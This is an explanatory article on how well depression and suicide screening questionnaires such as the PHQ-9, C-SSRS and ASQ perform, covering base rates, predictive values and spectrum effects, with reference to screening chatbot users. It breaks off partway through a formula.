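# How well mental health screening questionnaires work in the general population, and what that means for screening chatbot users

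## Screening questionnaires and the people who answer them

Mental health screening questionnaires are short sets of fixed questions that help doctors, hospitals and other organisations find people who may have an unrecognised disorder. Widely used examples are the PHQ-9, which asks about depression, and two suicide screeners, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) and the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ). Researchers built all three with patients. They used adults at medical clinics for the PHQ-9, depressed teenagers in a treatment study for the C-SSRS, and children and young adults in emergency departments for the ASQ.

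Suppose a company running an AI chatbot asked every user to complete one of these forms before their first conversation, and some users screened positive. A positive result would show at least that a person gave certain answers on a certain day. It would not by itself establish whether the person is depressed or suicidal, or whether they will come to harm later. The answers depend on who is filling in the form as well as on what the form asks.

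### The PHQ-9

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) presented the questionnaire as a quick measure of depression for busy clinics. The drug company Pfizer funded the questionnaire's development through an educational grant. Its nine items match the nine symptoms of depression in DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time: loss of interest, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and 10 is the usual cutoff for a positive screen.

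The diagnostic rule is a stricter way to read the same answers. For major depression, it requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The clinician then has to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode. A person can be positive by the cutoff without meeting this rule. For example, someone who sleeps badly, feels exhausted and has no appetite nearly every day, and has trouble concentrating on several days, scores 10 without reporting any low mood.

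Item 9 of the PHQ-9 asks about "thoughts that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself". This combines a passive wish to be dead with thoughts of self-harm, and it leaves out plans, intentions and past attempts. The item adds at most 3 points to the total score, so the total is a poor guide to how someone answered it. A person who reports such thoughts on several days can have a total of 1, while another with a total of 20 can report none. Anyone using the PHQ-9 to look for suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself, therefore has to read item 9 separately.

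Kroenke and colleagues collected questionnaires from 6,000 patients at primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. To check the scores, mental health professionals who had not seen them conducted structured telephone interviews with 580 of the primary care patients within 48 hours. They found major depression in 41 people, or 7%. A cutoff of 10 identified 36 of the 41 and correctly ruled out major depression in 88% of everyone else, which is good for a form of this length. But of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression, while 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder.

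### Two suicide screeners

Columbia University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Pittsburgh developed the C-SSRS with support from the US National Institute of Mental Health. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, they made it for a 2007 study of treatments to lower suicide risk among adolescents with depression. The full scale is a detailed interview. The short version, the screener, has at most six questions, which the Project says anyone can ask without mental health training.

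The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2022), a form for outpatient clinics, opens with two questions about whether, in the past month, the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. Only people who answer yes to the second question are asked the next three, which cover whether they have thought about how they might do it, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan that they meant to carry out. Everyone is asked question six, which is about behaviour. In the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *C-SSRS Screener with triage points* (2026), this question covers anything the person has ever done, started or prepared to do to end their life, with a follow-up on whether this happened in the past three months. The form then sorts people into low, moderate and high risk.

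Researchers agree less on what counts as a positive screen than on how to word the questions. Scudder, Rosin and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, reviewed 43 studies of suicide screening in young emergency patients. Researchers using the C-SSRS screener usually counted any recent suicidal thought, or a suicide attempt, as positive, but one team did not count a passive wish to be dead. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation study, scored ideation from 0 to 5 and classed only scores of 4 or more as "high risk". The Columbia Lighthouse Project encourages each organisation to set its own thresholds, so two chatbot companies could ask identical questions and flag very different shares of their users.

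Small changes in wording can also change people's answers. In one of the studies that Scudder and colleagues reviewed, Hatkevich and colleagues asked young emergency patients twice about past suicide attempts, once using the words "suicide attempt" and once giving only the definition. Ten percent said yes both times, 3% said yes only to the question with the term, and another 3% said yes only to the one with the definition.

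The ASQ is shorter and simpler to score. Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, wanted a screen that emergency staff without psychiatric training could use with patients who had come in for problems like an injured ankle or a stomach ache. They tried 17 questions on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 at three urban children's emergency departments, and kept four. Two ask whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead. The third asks about thoughts of killing oneself in the past week, and the fourth asks whether the patient has ever attempted suicide. A yes to any of the four makes the screen positive, so a person who attempted suicide many years ago and is now well will screen positive every time.

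The current form, NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, dated September 2025, is for adults as well as young people. Everyone who screens positive answers a fifth question, on whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. If they say yes, the result is an "acute positive" and staff keep them in sight until they have had a full evaluation. If they say no, they need a brief safety assessment, which staff may skip for an adult whose only yes to the first four questions was about an attempt more than a year ago. A young person's refusal to answer counts as a non-acute positive, while an adult's refusal does not count as a positive. These instructions are written for settings where a clinician is nearby.

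### Four uses of the same form

An organisation can use a questionnaire to screen, diagnose, predict or monitor, and evidence that it works for one purpose does not show that it works for the others.

Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues (2014), in *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)*, define depression screening as the use of questionnaires to find unrecognised major depression in patients who have not been identified as at risk. A positive screen is a reason to look more closely. To make a diagnosis, a clinician interviews the person to establish whether they meet the criteria for a disorder and whether something else explains the symptoms.

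Researchers sometimes treat a high questionnaire score as a diagnosis. *Sex Difference in the Association between High-sensitivity C-reactive Protein and Depression*, which used a 2016 Korean national health survey, defined depression as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. That definition may work for comparing large groups, but it would be a mistake to use it to tell an individual that they have depression. In the original American study, roughly two-thirds of the patients who scored 10 or more did not have major depression.

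Testing whether a questionnaire predicts suicidal behaviour requires following people over time. Horowitz and colleagues reported that the ASQ caught 97% of young patients at elevated suicide risk, but they judged risk using a longer questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, completed at the same visit. The 97% therefore measures how well the ASQ detects serious suicidal thoughts at the time of screening. The researchers acknowledged that the longer questionnaire might not predict suicidal behaviour, and they did not follow the patients to see who later made an attempt.

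Monitoring means repeating the form with someone whose illness is already known, to see whether treatment is working. Kroenke and colleagues hoped the PHQ-9 could be used this way, and provisionally proposed treating a score that had fallen by half and was below 10 as a sign of improvement. Their study measured patients only once, so it could not show whether scores change as patients recover.

### How researchers express accuracy

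Researchers test a screen by comparing each person's result with their result on a better measure, called the reference standard. For depression, this is normally a diagnostic interview. Thombs and colleagues accept only interviews held within two weeks of the questionnaire, because the criteria for major depression concern the past two weeks. The target condition is the condition the screen is meant to find, and the base rate is the share of the group that has it.

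The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 people who complete a depression questionnaire and then have an interview.

| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Negative screen | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the screen clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both measure how often the screen is right, given whether a person has the condition.

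Someone reading a completed form knows the result but not whether the person has the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. In the table it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, and the other 95 are false positives. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who do not have the condition, here 855 of 865, or 99%. A flagged person in this example therefore has about a 30% chance of being ill, not the 90% that the specificity might suggest. The NPV is also less impressive than it may seem, because 95% of the people screened did not have depression to begin with.

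Thombs and colleagues note that studies mostly report sensitivity and specificity, although predictive values are more useful in practice. One reason to be cautious with predictive values is that PPV depends on the base rate as well as the test, so a PPV from one group can be badly misleading in another.

### Degrees of "unselected"

An unselected population is a group of people who answer a screening questionnaire because they are present or registered somewhere, not because they sought mental health care or showed symptoms. Hardly any group is completely unselected, so it makes more sense to ask how much selection took place before the screening.

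In the ASQ study, the longer questionnaire found elevated risk in 47% of patients who had come for psychiatric reasons, against 4% of those who had come for medical or surgical ones. The PPV of the ASQ was 71% in the psychiatric group and 39% in the medical group, even though the screen made proportionally fewer false alarms among the medical patients, with a specificity of 94% against 66%. The 39% is based on only 33 positive screens, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 58%.

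Primary care patients are less strongly selected. They have a reason to see a doctor, though usually a physical one, and Thombs and colleagues put major depression among them at 5% to 10%. Some emergency departments screen only patients with psychiatric complaints, while others screen everyone. Scudder and colleagues found that about a fifth of young patients screened positive where staff asked everyone, and more than half where they asked only psychiatric patients. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* describes a broader programme, though still one limited to people at a hospital. One medical centre in the southeastern United States gave the ASQ to emergency and admitted patients aged 12 and over, and recorded 76,924 screenings in a year.

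A national survey sample comes closer, because it reaches people who have no contact with a clinic. The differences between these groups are not always large or in the expected direction. *Identifying and Managing Suicidality in Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Chu, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) cites 4% as the share of the general US population that has contemplated suicide, and 1% to 10% for primary care outpatients. Such figures also depend heavily on whether the question covers the past week or a whole lifetime.

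Some people may not complete a questionnaire even when the policy is to ask everyone. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of American Indian patients, 26,896 of 42,915 cases (62.7%) had a completed ASQ on record. No one had validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations, according to the same study. Horowitz and colleagues had excluded patients who did not speak English and those who could not follow the questions because of cognitive impairment or developmental disability, and they found lower sensitivity among Black participants. According to *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, C-SSRS results are likewise only as good as the evidence that the scale works in each new population it is used in.

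Depression studies are also distorted by including people already in treatment, whom a screening programme would not need to find. Thombs and colleagues cite a finding that more than 95% of accuracy studies did this. A chatbot company that screened all its users would also include people in treatment, so some of its positive results would come from users whose doctors already know about their depression.

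Nobody picks an app's users for their symptoms, but the users do choose the app. A companion chatbot that appeals to lonely people may therefore have a very different base rate of mental health conditions among its users from an assistant that people use to work on spreadsheets. Neither group necessarily resembles a national sample, let alone patients at a clinic. To learn what a positive result means among its own users, a company would have to arrange diagnostic interviews with a sample of them, including some who screened negative.

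## How predictive value depends on the base rate

A screen's PPV for a particular group can be calculated from its sensitivity, its specificity, and the base rate in that group, or a fair estimate of it. For rare conditions, the PPV is far lower than one would expect from the sensitivity and specificity.

### The formula

Take a group of N people, a share p of whom have the target condition, and write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then N·p people have the condition, and the screen flags Se·N·p of them. The other N·(1 − p) people do not have it, and the screen wrongly flags (1 − Sp)·N·(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correctly flagged people by everyone flagged gives the PPV. N appears in every term and cancels out:

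PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 5%, the formula gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. This matches the 40 in 135 from the invented group of 1,000 people. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a test result given an illness into the probability of the illness given the result.

The sum is easier with odds. Odds compare the number of people who have the condition with the number who do not, so a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. In this form:

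odds after a positive result = odds before the test × Se / (1 − Sp)

The multiplier, Se / (1 − Sp), is the positive likelihood ratio. It is how many times more common a positive result is among people with the condition than among people without it. Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, give a common rule of thumb that a ratio close to 1 has no clinical use and a ratio above 10 is likely to be useful. But how useful it is depends on the chance of illness before the test. A ratio of 10 raises a 25% chance of illness to 77%, but a 1% chance to only 9%.

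### One test at four base rates

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would be slightly more accurate than the PHQ-9 was in its original study. Such a test would have a positive likelihood ratio of 9. The table shows the expected results if 10,000 people took it.

| Base rate | People with the condition | Correctly flagged | False positives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
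| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 99.99% |

In every row, the test detects nine in ten of the people who have the condition. As the condition gets rarer, true positives become fewer, while the number of false positives levels off at about 1,000 because almost no one taking the test has the condition. At a base rate of 0.1%, a positive result still raises a person's chance of having the condition from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 112, but about 111 of every 112 positive results are false.

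The base rate depends on the condition being screened for as well as the group, and suicide is far rarer than depression. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, quote a calculation by Bryan for an imaginary scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, much better than any real one. Its PPV would be 96% in a group where one person in five dies by suicide, but only 1.3% across the United States, where there are 13 suicides per 100,000 people.

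The base rate of a future event also depends on the period the prediction covers. Fewer people die in a week than in a year, so a prediction about the coming week has a lower PPV, although clinicians usually want to know about the coming week. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. They estimated about 77 false positives for every correct prediction of suicide over one year, and about 660 over one week. They took the accuracy figures from studies that followed patients for more than five years on average, and assumed that the same figures hold for a single week. A scale could be more or less accurate than that over a short period, but it would have to be far more accurate to make up for a base rate about eight times lower.

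### Rosen, Meehl and the infrequent event

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1954, when Rosen described it in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*. He used suicide as his example and argued that the same limits apply to predicting any other infrequent behaviour or event. He also called for researchers to classify patients more finely, which can help because a test's PPV is higher in a subgroup with a higher base rate.

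A year later, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) turned the argument into a standard for psychological tests in general. A clinician who knows only the base rate can make many correct decisions by assuming that every patient belongs to the larger group, and Meehl and Rosen wrote that an efficient test has to produce more correct decisions than that. They complained that nobody could tell whether most published tests did so, because base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed their colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy. An example of this mistake is to conclude that someone who sleeps badly is 90% likely to be depressed because 90% of depressed people sleep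 badly.

The test in the table classifies 90% of people correctly at every base rate. When 1% of people have the condition, a clinician who simply assumes that everyone is well classifies 99% correctly. The test is more accurate than giving everyone the same result only when the base rate is between 10% and 90%.

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of University of Minnesota lecture slides, gives a real example from one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45%, a cutoff of 100 sorted 88% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common outcome. At a base rate of 16%, the same cutoff sorted 84% correctly, no better than guessing, and a cutoff of 90 sorted only 74% correctly.

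This standard counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept in suicide screening, so a screen can fail it and still be worth using. But it does show that a phrase like "90% accurate" means little without the base rate.

Alex Pokorny later tested suicide prediction on 4,800 patients admitted consecutively to the psychiatric wards of a veterans' hospital (*Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, 1983). His team assessed them with most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and attempts, but the team failed in every effort to identify those patients individually. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, report that only 3.7% of his high-risk predictions were correct, and that most of the patients who died by suicide came from the low-risk group.

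Pokorny also calculated how much a better test would have helped, according to Carter and colleagues. At his unit's suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 33%. With a more realistic 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the PPV would fall to 2%. The unit treated psychiatric inpatients, whose suicide rate was nearly 40 times the figure Bryan used for the American population.

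### Why a high NPV proves little

The NPV in the table is very high at low base rates, but it would be for almost any test. Suppose an organisation screened 10,000 people by tossing a coin, and 1% of them had the condition. Coin tosses would clear about 5,000 people, 4,950 of them correctly, for an NPV of 99%, but would miss half of the people with the condition.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports a similar result from a statistical model that used health records to predict suicidal behaviour among people with multiple sclerosis. Of 7,560 patients, 52 (0.7%) later showed such behaviour. At its strictest setting, the model found one of the 52 and had an NPV of 99%. Declaring all 7,560 patients safe would also have given an NPV of 99%.

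A fairer way to judge a negative result is by how much it lowers a person's risk. At a base rate of 1%, a negative result on the 90/90 test lowers the chance of illness from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. A coin flip leaves it at 1 in 100, even though both have an NPV of 99% or more.

### Specificity, sensitivity and the cutoff

When a condition is rare, improving a test's specificity raises its PPV far more than improving its sensitivity. At a base rate of 1%, the 90/90 test has a PPV of 8.3%. If 10,000 people took the test and it had perfect sensitivity, it would find 10 more people with the condition, and its PPV would rise to 9.2%. If its specificity rose to 99% instead, false positives would fall from 990 to 99, and its PPV would rise to 48%. Specificity has the larger effect because it applies to the 9,900 people without the condition, while sensitivity applies only to the 100 who have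 it.

The base rate and the specificity together set the highest PPV a test can reach. Carter and colleagues conclude that "prevalence imposes a ceiling on PPV", but a test with no false positives would have a PPV of 100% however rare the condition. In practice, the specificity required becomes unrealistically high as conditions get rarer. At 13 suicides per 100,000 people, even a test that missed nobody would need a specificity of about 99.987% for half of its positive results to be right.

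Raising a questionnaire's cutoff, for example by counting a PHQ-9 score as positive from 15 instead of 10, increases specificity because fewer people without depression score that high. But the higher cutoff also misses more of the people with depression. How many more it misses for a given gain in specificity depends on how well the test separates the two groups, and with a weak test the number can be large.

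In the multiple sclerosis study, the loosest setting in the published results had a specificity of 48%. It flagged 3,961 patients and found 47 of the 52 who later showed suicidal behaviour. A stricter setting, with a specificity of 95%, flagged 90% fewer patients (387) but found only 12 of the 52. The PPV rose from about 1% to 3%, so 97% of the flags were still false. At a specificity of 99%, the model found only one case and the PPV fell back to about 1%, although an estimate based on one case is unreliable.

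### Screening in two stages

Another way to reduce false positives is to give everyone a short screen and give a second test only to those who screen positive. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 1%, the 90/90 test flags 1,080, of whom 90 have the condition, so the base rate among those flagged is 8.3%. If they take a second 90/90 test whose errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 people with the condition and 99 of the 990 without it. The PPV is then 81 in 180, or 45%.

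The odds form gives the same answer, since multiplying 1 to 99 by 9 twice gives 81 to 99. But the initial screen missed 10 of the 100 people with the condition and the second test missed 9 more, so the two-stage procedure has a sensitivity of 81%, lower than either test alone. A third independent test would raise the PPV to 88% and lower the sensitivity to 73%.

All this assumes that a person must test positive on both tests. If a positive result on either were enough, sensitivity would rise to 99%, specificity would fall to 81%, and the PPV would be 5%, lower than for one test alone. The ASQ works this way, since a yes to any of its four questions makes the screen positive. Adding questions to a form like that catches more people but usually lowers the PPV.

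Two tests are independent if, among people without the condition, those flagged by the first are no more likely than the others to test positive on the second, and the same holds among people with the condition. Two questionnaires filled in by the same person are almost never independent. The parent of a newborn who scores high on one depression form because of broken sleep and exhaustion will score high on another for the same reason. Someone who tends to choose more extreme answers will do so on both forms, and someone determined to hide suicidal thoughts can hide them on both.

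Suppose that half of the 990 people with false positives also test positive on the second questionnaire, instead of one in ten, and that 86 of the 90 people with true positives test positive again. The second questionnaire can still have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% when everyone takes it, but the PPV after both stages is 86 in 581, or about 15%, instead of 45%. If both questionnaires flagged exactly the same people, the PPV would stay at 8.3%. Vrieze says that independent, valid tests are ideal but rare, and that combining correlated tests is tricky because the correlation may differ between people with and without the condition.

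Some direct evidence shows that false positives can be at higher risk than the people a test clears. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* followed a population-representative sample of Norwegian teenagers, 156 of whom reported their first suicide attempt in a later survey. Teenagers whom the model had wrongly classified as having already attempted suicide were roughly three to seven times as likely to report a first attempt later as those it had cleared, depending on where the researchers set the threshold. A second-stage test will therefore have to sort many people who don't have the condition but are close to it, which makes them hard to clear.

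A clinician's interview is a better second stage than another questionnaire because the clinician can ask why the person is sleeping badly. But the interview is not fully independent of the first stage, because it relies on the same person being willing to talk.

### Do sensitivity and specificity stay the same?

Every calculation so far has changed the base rate and held sensitivity and specificity constant, as textbooks usually do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as "inherently stable", though it notes in brackets that they may vary in practice. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the assumption to Ledley and Lusted, who thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the nature of the disease and not on the population. It argues that they were wrong, both because most tests apply a cutoff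 to a continuous trait and because people with a disease are more severely ill in some populations than in others.

This change in a test's accuracy from one group to another is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing it in 1978. Any measurement contains some error, but a small error changes the result only for people close to the line between ill and well. A test will therefore misclassify a larger share of a group with many people near that line than of a group of very ill and very healthy people, even if both groups have the same base rate.

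Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a trait that varies smoothly across a population and defined disease as a value above a fixed threshold. When they shifted the whole population down, so that fewer people had the disease, specificity rose because most healthy people were now far below the threshold. Sensitivity fell because most of the remaining cases were only just above it. Across the simulated range, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and likelihood ratios changed tenfold. On this model, a screen moved from a clinic to the general population should wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy people and miss a larger share of cases.

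In the ASQ study, specificity was much higher among the medical patients than among the psychiatric patients, which fits the point about false alarms. If it had been as low as in the psychiatric group, the medical patients' PPV would have been about 11% instead of 39%, so the spectrum effect partly made up for their low base rate.

A screen can also seem more accurate than it would be in practice if researchers tested it on artificially distinct groups. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the invented example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of patients with a cough or sore throat have one. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which imply a PPV of 78% in the doctor's practice. Another study tested the general population and found 72%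 sensitivity and 92% specificity, which imply a PPV of 50%. A doctor who relied on the clinic study would overestimate the PPV by 28 percentage points, even after correctly adjusting for the base rate.

A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary between groups, which is called a spectrum effect, without changing what a positive result means. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use the word "bias" only when the likelihood ratio changes too. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and a test with 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity both have a likelihood ratio of 9. At the same base rate they have the same PPV, but the second misses 28% of cases instead of 10%. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* found a broadly similar trade-off, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity in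 groups where more people reported suicidal ideation.

The published accuracy of a mental health questionnaire may not hold where the disorder is less common. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* tested two sets of cutoffs for somatic symptom disorder, in which people have distressing physical symptoms and worry excessively about them. Earlier researchers had recommended both sets based on studies in settings where the disorder was common. Among unselected primary care patients, the stricter set flagged 9% and the other 23%, and the stricter set's published accuracy figures were inconsistent with these results. The study could not determine the correct figures because the patients had no diagnostic interviews for comparison.

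The usual size of this effect is uncertain. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses of test accuracy, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between the base rate and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that the base rate rose. At that rate, moving the 90/90 test from a clinic with a base rate of 10% to a population with a base rate of 1% would raise its specificity from 90% to between 91% and 94.5%. If sensitivity did not fall, the PPV in that population would be between 9% and 14% instead of 8.3%, compared with 50% in the clinic.

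## What a positive PHQ-9 means in the general population

The original PHQ-9 study found only 41 people with major depression, too few to measure the form's accuracy precisely. More than a hundred studies have since compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews, and a group led from McGill University has pooled the data from most of them. The group's figures are the best available, but nearly all the people clinicians interviewed in these studies were medical patients. When applied to a national survey, the figures predict many more positive results than the survey found.

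### The pooled accuracy studies

*Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) used the original records of 17,357 adults from 58 studies. The records included each person's score and diagnosis, so the researchers could calculate the accuracy of every cutoff in every study. Published summaries don't allow this, because researchers often report only the cutoffs that worked well in their own sample. An earlier meta-analysis of published results found that sensitivity sometimes rose as the cutoff rose. This can't happen within one group of people, because a higher cutoff can't flag more of them.

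*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) extended the pool to 100 studies and 44,503 adults, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression. It excluded anyone recruited from a psychiatric service or because of known symptoms of depression.

In the 47 studies with the most thorough type of interview, a cutoff of 10 had an average sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and an average specificity of 85% (82% to 87%). Results from individual studies varied much more widely than these intervals.

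Some participants already had a mental health diagnosis or were in treatment. Among those who definitely had neither, specificity was 89% and sensitivity was unchanged. Specificity was typically about 3 percentage points higher in men than in women, and 5 points higher in people aged 60 or over than in younger people. A service used mostly by young women would therefore probably get somewhat more false positives than average.

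### Why the type of interview matters

The studies used three types of interview as the reference standard. In a semi-structured interview, such as the SCID, a trained clinician asks standard questions, follows up on unclear answers and judges whether each symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, such as the CIDI, someone without clinical training reads a script word for word. The MINI is a much shorter scripted interview, which its developers deliberately made over-inclusive. The table shows Negeri and colleagues' results for a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10, with the PPV that each pair of sensitivity and specificity figures implies at a base rate of 5%.

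| Interview | Studies | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured | 47 | 11,234 | 85% | 85% | 23% |
| Fully structured | 20 | 17,167 | 64% | 88% | 22% |
| MINI | 33 | 16,102 | 74% | 89% | 26% |

The PHQ-9 seems to miss 15% of people with depression when compared with semi-structured interviews, and 36% when compared with fully structured (scripted) ones. Levis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that errors in the scripted interviews may explain the difference. They had previously found that scripted interviews diagnosed major depression in more people with few symptoms, and in fewer people with many symptoms, than semi-structured interviews did. Someone with few symptoms has a low PHQ-9 score, so if a scripted interview wrongly diagnoses them with depression, they count as a case that the PHQ-9 missed.

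Scripted interviews also seem to give less consistent results. When researchers interviewed the same people twice, agreement between the two diagnoses was 0.74 for the SCID and 0.52 for the scripted CIDI, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both tests were small, with 51 and 60 people.

It is hard to know how accurate the PHQ-9 is in the general population, because the pooled studies include no large sample with both a typical rate of major depression and diagnoses by clinicians. Only two of the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews recruited people outside medical care, and 19% of their 567 participants had major depression, which is not typical of the public. Four of the studies that used fully structured interviews also recruited outside medical care. Their 8,219 participants had a more typical rate of 5%, but the diagnoses came from scripted interviews.

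### Cutoffs that arise by chance

Many researchers choose the cutoff that works best in their own data, usually the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and then report how accurate the questionnaire is at that cutoff. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) tested how misleading this is by treating the 44,503 people in the pool as a complete population and repeatedly drawing random samples from it, each representing a new study.

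The best cutoff in the whole population was 8. This differs from the usual 10 partly because the researchers combined all three types of interview for this analysis. They did not recommend 8 for clinical use. In 1,000 samples of 100 people, the apparent best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples identified 8. On average, estimates of sensitivity from these samples were 6.4 percentage points too high. With 1,000 people per sample, the apparent best cutoff still ranged from 5 to 11, but the average error in sensitivity fell to 1.8 points. The bias almost disappeared when the researchers fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance.

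All of these differences were due to chance, because every sample came from the same population. Real studies are often small enough for chance to cause similar differences. The median study in the pool had 194 participants, and the median number with major depression was 28.

The best cutoff can vary by chance from sample to sample, which is a reason to doubt claims that particular groups need their own. *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhou, Radojčić and colleagues, 2023) reports a best cutoff of 11 among Lithuanian university students during the pandemic, compared with 8 in pooled data from before it. The paper suggests that the spectrum effect may contribute to the difference. But it tested only 560 students, and Levis and colleagues found cutoffs as high as 11 by chance in samples of 1,000. A chatbot company that chose a cutoff by testing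 a few hundred of its users could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference, and would probably overestimate the share of depressed users it was identifying.

### The simple calculation

The World Health Organization estimates that about 5% of adults have depression. At that rate, 500 of every 10,000 adults who complete the PHQ-9 have depression. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the questionnaire correctly flags 425 of those 500 and wrongly flags 1,425 of the other 9,500. So 425 of the 1,850 positive results are correct, a PPV of 23%. In primary care, where the 2019 study found a base rate of 12% and somewhat higher accuracy, about half of positive results were correct.

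*Reliability and validity of the Thai version of the PHQ-9* measured a similar PPV directly. Interviewers using the MINI diagnosed major depression in 6.8% of the patients, and the PPV at a cutoff of 9 was 21%. Applying the stricter diagnostic rule to the same answers raised the PPV to 67% but identified only 53% of the patients with depression. All of these figures are rough because only 19 patients in the study had major depression.

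Raising the cutoff involves the same trade-off. At a cutoff of 15, Negeri and colleagues found a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 52%. The PPV would be 41% at a 5% base rate, but the screen would miss nearly half of the people with depression.

### What a national survey shows

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines a large sample of Americans and includes the PHQ-9. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 8,301 adults surveyed before the pandemic. Of these, 788 scored 10 or more, which is 9.5% without weighting the sample to match the national population.

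This is too few for the pooled accuracy figures to be right for this group. With a specificity of 85%, the PHQ-9 would flag 15% of people who are not depressed, so it would have flagged about 1,245 people even if nobody in the survey had depression. If some people did, it would have flagged more. The problem is also clear from the standard formula for working back from the share of people flagged to the true base rate:

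true base rate = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 9.5% of people flagged and a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the formula gives an impossible prevalence of about −8% (−0.055 / 0.70). Kohrt, Gurung and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?* that the formula can give negative results when a condition is rare and the specificity is low.

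The specificity in this survey must therefore be higher than 85%. It would be 90.5% even if all 788 positive results were false, and higher if any were correct. Köse and colleagues think the mismatch arises because accuracy studies usually recruit people at higher risk of depression than the general public. The higher specificity also fits the spectrum effect, in which specificity rises as the base rate falls.

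Since the share of people flagged is known, the PPV can be calculated without assuming a specificity:

PPV = Se·p / 0.095

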